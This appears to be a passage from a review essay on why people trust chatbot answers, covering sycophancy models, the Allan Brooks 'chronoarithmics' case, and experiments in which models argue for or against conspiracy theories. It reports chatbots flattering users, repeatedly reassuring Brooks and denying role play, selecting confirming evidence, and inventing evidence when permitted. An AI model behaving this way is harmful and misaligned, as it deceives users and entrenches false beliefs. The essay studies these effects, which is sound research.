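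Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately designed their questions so that the advice would be bad. If it had been good, fewer "I don't know" answers might only have meant that people knew more. Bad advice let them show that people accept an answer even when it makes them do worse. But they didn't test whether people suspend judgment as rarely when the advice is usually right, or whether people would notice if a reliable chatbot began to make things up.

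Accepting a film detail is also very different from believing in an invented structure. Someone who thinks Asenath has a falcon is wrong about only one detail of a real film, whereas the employee has to make several inferences to believe in the whole retry queue. An employee who had stopped thinking would skip the inferences that take effort, and might wait all morning for the report without being able to explain how the queue works.

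## The view that reasonable readers are misled by a biased source

If trusting a chatbot usually works out, people who are misled by one may not have reasoned badly. On this view, the fault lies with the chatbot, which supplies misleading evidence. Its users draw the conclusions that such evidence would normally support. The employee who waits for a report from an imaginary retry queue is reasoning as sensibly as a driver who follows a road sign that somebody has turned round.

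### Why people take others' word for things

Most of what people know about history, medicine or distant countries comes from what others have told them, which philosophers call testimony. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree it is an important source of knowledge. They disagree about how much is required of the listener. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes two camps. Reductionists treat believing a speaker as a kind of inference, so listeners need their own reasons to trust what they hear. Anti-reductionists require less of listeners.

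Regular users of a chatbot could meet even the stricter standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who tells you that your team won last night. If you know she is a reliable sports reporter and have no reason to doubt her this time, you are justified in believing her. A chatbot that has answered hundreds of a user's questions correctly has a similar record of reliability.

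The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners interpret speech by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Cooperative speakers don't say what they believe to be false or have no good evidence for, and they mention whatever the listener needs to know. So a colleague who blames a retry queue probably has evidence that it exists, and she would presumably have mentioned a serious doubt. A language model's training doesn't ensure that its explanations are based on evidence or that they include serious reasons for doubt.

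### When checking is worth the trouble

Nobody has time to check every answer, even from a source that is sometimes wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They put this in words, but a simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

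$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose the employee thinks the chatbot is wrong one time in ten and would lose an hour by acting on a wrong answer. The expected loss is six minutes, so a fifteen-minute conversation with a programmer isn't worth it. If a whole eight-hour day depends on the report, the expected loss is 48 minutes, and the conversation is a bargain.

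Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. People accepted its wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which take less effort to solve. They accepted them less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

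Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions when the route was a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was a line drawn on the maze. In one group of 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

These results count against the idea that people simply stop judging, because a fixed habit of accepting answers wouldn't change with effort and reward in this way. But the results don't show that people balance effort and reward correctly. The paid participants in the film experiments also became more careful, and they still lost money by following the AI.

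An invented structure affects both sides of the formula. Anyone who looks closely at a maze can see a wall, but to check for a retry queue the employee has to read the code or ask someone who has, so *c* is high. The employee also has to estimate *p* from the chatbot's past answers. Most of those were probably about common subjects, where models seldom go wrong, so the estimate will be too low for a question about one company's unusual program. As a result, an employee can follow the rule exactly and still skip the most important checks.

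One easy check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but this only helps if the second answer doesn't depend on what the user now believes.

### Examples that suit the user's guess

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that it can make people more certain of a mistake even if they reason perfectly. They treat sycophancy as a biased way of choosing examples, in which the chatbot takes them from whatever the user has just proposed instead of from the world, as an impartial chatbot would.

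Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a manager wants to know why some reports are late. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is size and a 40% chance that it is the date. If the cause is size, three-quarters of late reports will be large, and if it is the date, a quarter will. She tells the chatbot her best guess and asks for an example of a late report. The chatbot ignores the company's records and makes up an example to suit her guess. It describes a large report three-quarters of the time if she guessed size, and a quarter of the time if she guessed the date.

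The manager takes the example for a real report and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A large report raises her belief in size from 60% to 82%, and a small one lowers it to 33%. If she makes each guess with the probability she assigns to it, there are four possible outcomes.

| Her guess | The chatbot's example | How often | Her belief in size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large report | 45% | 82% |
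| Size | Small report | 15% | 33% |
| Date | Large report | 10% | 82% |
| Date | Small report | 30% | 33% |

The average of the last column, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is 60%, exactly where she started.

Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. Write *h* for a possible explanation, *d*<sub>0</sub> for what the user knew at the start, *h*\* for the guess and *d*<sub>1</sub> for the chatbot's example. The user picks *h*\* with probability *p*(*h*\*|*d*<sub>0</sub>), and the chatbot then picks an example that *h*\* would produce. Taking all possible guesses together, the probability of a particular example is

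$$\sum_{h^*} p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)$$

The user, who thinks the example comes from the world, updates to

$$p(h\mid d_0,d_1)=\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}$$

To find the average belief afterwards, multiply this by the probability of each example and add up the results. That probability is the same as the bottom of the fraction, so the two cancel and leave

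$$\sum_{d_1} p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0)$$

because the probabilities of all the examples under *h* add up to one. The user already expected each kind of example exactly as often as the chatbot supplies it, so on average the examples can't teach her anything.

Individual users' beliefs do change, though. If the manager sticks with her guess and asks for more examples, most of the examples will keep matching it. Out of a hundred such managers, about sixty would end up almost certain that size was the cause, and about forty almost certain that the date was. On average they still put 60% on size, and no more of them are right than before, but all of them now feel that they have looked into it. Real examples would gradually lead them to favour whichever explanation best predicted the actual late reports.

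### The 2-4-6 experiment

In 1960 Peter Wason asked people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. Most people guessed a rule, such as "even numbers going up by two", and proposed sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so these sets fitted it too and seemed to confirm guesses that were too narrow. Looking for confirming cases can be reasonable, and it works well when the thing people are looking for is rare.

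Batista and Griffiths adapted the task for 557 people, who each played three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule this time was that all three numbers were even. In each round, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, and the chatbot supplied the later sets. The instructions given to the chatbot differed between five groups, four of which are included here.

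| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing (default GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the remaining group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking but none about which numbers to choose, and 11.8% of people found the rule. That is twice the rate with default GPT, so praise alone probably didn't keep people from finding it.

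The most important finding is that people discovered the rule far less often with default GPT than with random numbers, and a gap of almost 24 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Other comparisons are weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming numbers than with contradicting ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant. They also describe default GPT and the confirming chatbot as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 points, twice the share of people who found the rule with default GPT, so it doesn't establish that the two were very similar.

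More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who got confirming numbers. If the most confused people gave up, random numbers would look more helpful than they were. But even if a similar share of the random group gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%, roughly four times the rate with default GPT.

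Even with random numbers, most people didn't find the rule. The main benefit was that they became less sure of the wrong one. Confirming numbers misled people into becoming surer of the wrong rule, even though the chatbot was instructed to show only sets that obeyed the real one.

Participants in this experiment had to state the rule, so it measured what structure they had in mind, which most experiments on AI advice don't do. However, the task was an abstract puzzle that took about five minutes, and the result doesn't prove that participants were reasoning well. A perfect reasoner would become more confident after seeing numbers that fit their guess, but so would someone who just enjoys being right. Telling some participants how the chatbot picked its numbers could distinguish these two explanations, because only a good reasoner would then discount the numbers.

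### Spirals in simulated conversations

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. Their subject is what they call delusional spiralling, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot at length. The simulated user starts out unsure whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

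1. The user states an opinion. A user who thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous will take that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, like two headlines from the day's news.
3. It chooses one thing to report.
4. The user updates her belief and begins the next round.

The chatbot's level of sycophancy, π, is the probability that in any round it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or not. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of π for leading models of 50% to 70%.

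In the simulations, the user began by giving the false claim a 50% chance of being true. Each fact had a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. A report in favour of the false claim would therefore be 1.5 times as likely if that claim were true (3/5 divided by 2/5). A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on the claim by 1.5 for each report in favour of it and divides them by 1.5 for each report against it. After *n* more reports for the claim than against it, her odds are 1.5<sup>*n*</sup> to one.

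| Reports for the claim, minus reports against | Odds | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Twelve net confirmations are enough to take her from complete uncertainty to 99% confidence. They also come faster as her belief grows, because the more she believes a claim, the more often she says so and the more often a sycophantic chatbot supports it.

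Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, and counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often even when π was only 0.1, and in half the conversations when π was 1. A chatbot that made up reports at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer.

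The first of the two remedies they tried was a chatbot that could report only true facts but could still choose between them. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still favor facts that supported the user's opinion. In the simulation, when the user states the false opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two available facts supports it, whereas an impartial chatbot would report a supporting fact 40% of the time. A user who doubts the flu vaccine might hear about a real allergic reaction but never about the large study that found no link between vaccines and autism.

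The second remedy was to warn the user. The forewarned user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how sycophantic hers was, so she had to estimate that too. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from 0.6 upwards because extreme sycophancy is easy to detect. The forewarned user spiralled more often with the truthful chatbot than with the one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a chatbot shows fewer signs of sycophancy when it selects truths than when it makes things up.

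The effect that the title claims for ideal reasoners is stronger in naive users than in forewarned ones. If someone starts out 50% sure of a false claim and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her, a standard result in probability implies that she will become 99% sure of it at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increase is sometimes small, but reply that even a tiny rate would affect many people.

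### Allan Brooks

One case that proponents of this view want to explain is that of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT about it. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts what followed. Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed like a "2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He wondered whether numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT was comparing his ideas to those of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

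ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and told Brooks that it could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Like bixonimania, chronoarithmics is an invented structure. Brooks believed in it enough to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and to watch for a black van outside his house. He may not have had a detailed mental model of it, since he had no training in programming and didn't know what his own code was doing.

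He had doubts from the beginning. Michigan Public (2026) quotes him recalling that he asked how somebody without a high-school diploma could be making mathematical discoveries, and ChatGPT answered that his unusual perspective was probably an advantage. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and was reassured every time. On 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in some kind of role play. It said no and offered the encryption keys he had supposedly cracked as proof.

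If Brooks had treated each reassurance as new evidence with the strength used in the simulations, 50 of them would have raised a one-in-a-million chance to 99.8%. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. Milton reports that the tools classified 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering him for being unique.

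Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after he changed how he asked about it. He had tried Google's Gemini once before, with questions that he later realised were leading, and it had replied that such a discovery would put him among the greatest minds in history. On 24 May, after dozens of researchers had ignored his emails, he described the situation to Gemini neutrally and asked for the odds that the theory was wrong. It replied that the chance the discovery was real was "approaching 0%". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT replied that none of it was true.

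Batista and Griffiths would largely expect this, since the same chatbot gave very different evidence once the question no longer favoured the user's hypothesis. The comparison is imperfect because Brooks was already troubled by the researchers' silence.

Other parts of the story fit the models less well. Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, but Brooks trusted the chatbot instead. He noticed the sycophancy and even called ChatGPT a "hype man", but unlike the forewarned user in the simulation, he didn't discount its replies for long. He was also sleeping badly and talking to it for more than ten hours a day. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, lists affectionate language and a mistaken belief that the AI is sentient among the hallmarks of such spirals, and neither model includes them.

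The complaint quotes dated messages but gives only Brooks's side. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

### Do people count each reply as new evidence?

Fifty reassurances from one chatbot should not count as fifty independent pieces of evidence. If a user knows that the chatbot would say yes regardless, a second yes adds nothing to the first, and in the simulation her belief should rise no higher than 60%. The naive user updates her belief correctly given her assumptions, but she is wrong about where the evidence comes from. Whether that counts as a lapse of reasoning depends on what she could have known. Brooks, who received constant praise for three weeks, had more opportunity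 to notice a pattern than a participant in the 2-4-6 experiment, who had only three rounds.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the best evidence on whether people make this mistake. They asked 1,500 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

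If people had taken those arguments at face value, the two sides should have moved further apart. They moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it, so that it misleads them mainly when it is more sycophantic than they are used to. Regular AI users moved closer together than other people did, which fits this explanation.

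Real users may therefore be more reasonable than the naive user in the models, and harder to mislead. But the chatbot in this experiment gave useful information along with the flattery, and it made people slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Allowing for bias works when something true is left afterwards, and in the case of chronoarithmics nothing true would have been left.

Sycophancy may affect confidence more than opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the most sycophantic version was right only 8.7% of the time, compared with 81.9% for a version told to be objective. Yet there was no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their minds about the policies.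 People who used the objective version were more likely to become less confident than those who used the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate effect on opinions.

Personal disputes may be different. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic replies made people surer that they were in the right in a conflict and less willing to make up. Conlon and Schwardmann object that the comparison was with an AI that didn't take the user's side, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

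Both mathematical models also begin with an idea that the user already has. Brooks supplied the first version of his theory, but the employee had never thought of a retry queue until the chatbot mentioned one. Sycophancy could explain why the employee becomes more confident by asking "So it's still in the queue?", but not why they believed the first answer. The view has to explain that first belief by the ordinary reasons for trusting testimony.

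The simulations also cannot show how often people spiral. Chandra and colleagues chose their settings arbitrarily from a range that seemed plausible, and different starting beliefs would give different rates. They cite almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to build. These are only the cases the group has found, and Conlon and Schwardmann put the number of weekly ChatGPT users alone at a billion. Louie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that it remains unclear how users and chatbots interact in such cases.

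## The view that readers mostly weigh arguments well

Few people besides Allan Brooks seem to have believed in chronoarithmics. Some psychologists think false ideas usually persuade few people, because people are fairly good at judging what others tell them and change their minds mainly when they hear good reasons. If so, Brooks and the employee waiting for the retry queue are exceptions. Arguments for true claims should also persuade more people than arguments for false ones, a difference called the truth advantage. Chatbots make this easier to test, since the same model can argue for either side.

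### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people must have ways of guarding against misinformation, because they rely on one another's word all the time even though speakers can often gain by misleading them. If listeners believed everything, they could lose more from deception than they gained by listening. The paper calls these safeguards epistemic vigilance and holds that they are compatible with a lot of trust. It compares this vigilance to how people walk down a crowded street, where they don't expect a collision but still watch where others are going, mostly without noticing.

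People can be vigilant about the speaker. A good informant must know the subject and be willing to share the truth, and children look for both from an early age. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will give false information.

People can also be vigilant about what a speaker says. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, and a conflict with one of them is a warning. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that doctors train for years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job. This check takes little effort because the related beliefs are already in mind, but it covers only those beliefs. The employee has no beliefs about the report program that a claim about the retry queue could contradict.

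Speakers can offer reasons to listeners who doubt them. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who helped write the paper, think human reasoning exists mainly so that people can produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others give them. Mercier also wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), a book about whom people trust and what they believe.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had earlier found evidence that people believe statements automatically and reject them only afterwards. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. If something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it made no difference to the participants whether a Monishna was a star, so they had no reason to be careful. Other researchers used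 statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

That reply works well for familiar subjects. It is harder to apply to an invented structure, because the employee cares about the report but knows as little about the queue as Gilbert's participants knew about Monishnas.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories seem a hard test of this view because their believers are reputed to ignore evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct believers had used evidence that was too weak or too general. They had GPT-4 Turbo talk with believers over three rounds and respond to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two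 months. People also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, attributes it to inconsistent screening of participants and a coding error that added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released a corrected dataset that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

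Later studies suggest that the content of the conversations matters more than the fact that an AI is talking. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. The title of *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* indicates that people don't have to know they are talking to an AI for the effect to occur.

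Facts may not be the only thing that helps, though. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of beliefs about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who discussed their suspicions with a model became less convinced of them than people who read a fact sheet or talked about something else. After a second attempt two months later, they were also half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. The conversations suggest that the model encouraged critical thinking and caution as well as rebutting particular claims.

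In all these experiments, the model argued against conspiracy theories, most of which are false. The results are good evidence that people respond to sound arguments, but they can't show whether people would have resisted unsound ones.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An AI fact-checker classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the one that required accuracy.

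| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o could lie, it raised people's belief in a theory about as much as it lowered it. Some newer models raised belief more than they lowered it and others did the opposite, but the truth had no consistent advantage. People rated GPT-4o's arguments for a theory as slightly stronger than its arguments against one. They had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgment.

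Large changes in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

The study's best support for the view that people respond to evidence comes from instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. With this instruction, the share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and people believed it less afterwards. When the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as before, so false conclusions were evidently harder to defend without false evidence.

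Even when told to use only true information, GPT-4o could still defend false claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Costello and colleagues conclude that people respond to anything that looks like a fact, since they can't check claims during a conversation. The instruction also relied on GPT-4o having a rough idea of which claims were false. It might do less against confabulation, where a model may have no true information to use instead.

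GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them, even when told to argue for them. Belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the model argue in favour.

After an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a warning that it might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and ended at 10%.

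These reversals could mean that people follow the better evidence once they have it, or that they tend to believe whichever chatbot they heard last, especially after a warning about the one before. The correction came within minutes, so the reversals don't show how correction would affect a belief held for weeks.

The last experiment also tested what people would tell others. Its 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and hardly changed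 with Gemini.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. The difference appeared even among people whose belief hadn't moved in the model's direction. If people are equally careful about invented diseases such as bixonimania, counting those who repeat a claim about it in public would underestimate how many believe it.

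All these ratings are of a one-sentence statement of the theory. Someone whose rating rose from 50 to 65 may have come to believe a detailed account of who was plotting and how, or may just have decided that the theory was partly true.

### Learning from a track record

Readers who can't judge an argument may still be able to judge its source by how often that source has been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls). They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer.

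In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. In the last, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each discussion and others didn't. The table gives the share who adopted the assistant's answer to the last question.

| Last question | Assistant's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
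|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | 4 right | 95% | 90% |
| One the person was unsure about | 2 right | 80% | 88% |
| One the person was unsure about | 0 right | 61% | 89% |
| One the person was right and confident about | 4 right | 67% | 38% |
| One the person was right and confident about | 0 right | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Even with feedback, when people were unsure, 61% followed an assistant they had just seen get four questions wrong.

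In that experiment, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the last question. Participants had been 95% sure of the right answer on average, but feedback had taught them that the assistant was reliable, and 67% of them abandoned the right answer after it argued against it. A good record can therefore leave people more exposed to a source's occasional errors. Someone whose chatbot has been right about common software all year is in much the same position when it describes a retry queue that doesn't exist.

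People sometimes noticed errors without acting on them. In the experiment without feedback on uncertain questions, participants rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to decide the assistant was unreliable. Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell whether the assistant had made mistakes or was deliberately misleading them.

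The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants, and gave everyone feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of discussions and with the human in 65%. This gap was already large in the first discussion, before anyone had seen how accurate the AI was. A good record also made more difference for the AI. On the last question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

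These advisers weren't experts, and they often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of discussions, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Participants may have doubted right answers because the advisers explained them badly, so the result doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a knowledgeable colleague.

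### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues cite Mercier's book among the reasons to expect a truth advantage. Someone defending a false position can fall into contradictions that the listener notices. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day ten. The answer is day nine. When the assistant had to argue for day five, it gave up in 54% of the discussions.

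In the experiment with human advisers, the humans were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. On the last question, they persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63% respectively, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much it means to find an argument convincing. Advisers had the right answer to the last question about half the time, so the odds that a successful argument was for the right answer were

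$$\frac{0.65}{0.33}\approx 2.0 \text{ for a person,}\qquad \frac{0.78}{0.63}\approx 1.2 \text{ for GPT-5.}$$

Participants who changed their answer moved to the right one about 66% of the time when another person had persuaded them, and 55% of the time when GPT-5 had. That difference could be due to chance, but on these questions a convincing argument from GPT-5 was only slightly better evidence than a coin toss.

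Across all four experiments, the AI's truth advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. It was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Most of the increase came from people whose first answer was right, because they became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose. Confidence had less effect on people whose first answer was wrong. One-line hints with no argument showed no truth advantage, so discussion seems to help people who already know something.

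Sperber and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this, since people need relevant beliefs to check a claim against. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject is likely to have few of them. Even when people were at least 90% confident in their answers, 45% of those answers were wrong, though Jones and colleagues had chosen difficult questions.

People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of the trait. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave better answers at first but were no harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues take this to mean that a willingness to think carefully may protect people more than knowledge of the subject. However, resisting an argument isn't the same as judging it well. The experiments also included few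 real experts, since only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced".

### When the world answers back

The view holds up best where people know something about the subject or soon find out who was right. In the experiments, feedback was immediate and unambiguous. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, as with financial or dietary advice, and that other causes of the outcome can obscure it. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

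Some invented structures are much easier to discover than others. Soundslice users who followed ChatGPT's advice found out at once because their uploads failed, which gave them good reason to trust it less about Soundslice the next time. Most of the researchers Brooks wrote to didn't reply, and he had to decide for himself what their silence meant.

The employee gets some feedback when the report still hasn't arrived by the afternoon. But the chatbot's explanation allows for that, since the database may have been busy all day. In the bixonimania case, the patient may even trust the chatbot more if their eyelids clear up by themselves.

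## Does an explanation persuade more than the bare answer?

A chatbot could tell the employee only that the missing report is in the retry queue, or it could also explain how the queue works. Most of the experiments above gave people an answer and its reasons together, so they can't show which of the two persuaded them. Researchers can test this by giving some people the answer with an explanation and others the same answer alone. The four accounts predict different results for this comparison.

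If people stop judging once they have an answer, a bare answer should persuade about as well as an explained one, because they are deferring to the chatbot and its wording matters little. If they take an answer to be true because it is coherent and easy to follow, an explanation should act as a cue that makes both right and wrong answers more persuasive. If they weigh arguments well, an explanation should inform them, and so help right answers more than wrong ones. The view that a biased source misleads reasonable readers makes a less clear prediction. Someone with good reason to trust a chatbot might accept its bare answer, but might also reasonably treat a detailed explanation as a sign that it had the facts.

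### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, provides two measures that help to tell these possibilities apart. Discriminability is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion reflects how willing they are to accept answers in general, and a lower criterion means greater willingness. If *H* is the share of right answers that people accept and *F* is the share of wrong answers they accept, then discriminability (*d*′) and the criterion (*c*) are

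$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A discriminability of zero means people accept right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose a reader accepts 69% of a chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones when the chatbot gives no reasons. These numbers are made up. Explanations could change these rates in two ways.

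| What the reader gets | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Explanations that act as a cue | 84% | 69% | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Explanations that inform | 77% | 40% | 1.0 | −0.25 |

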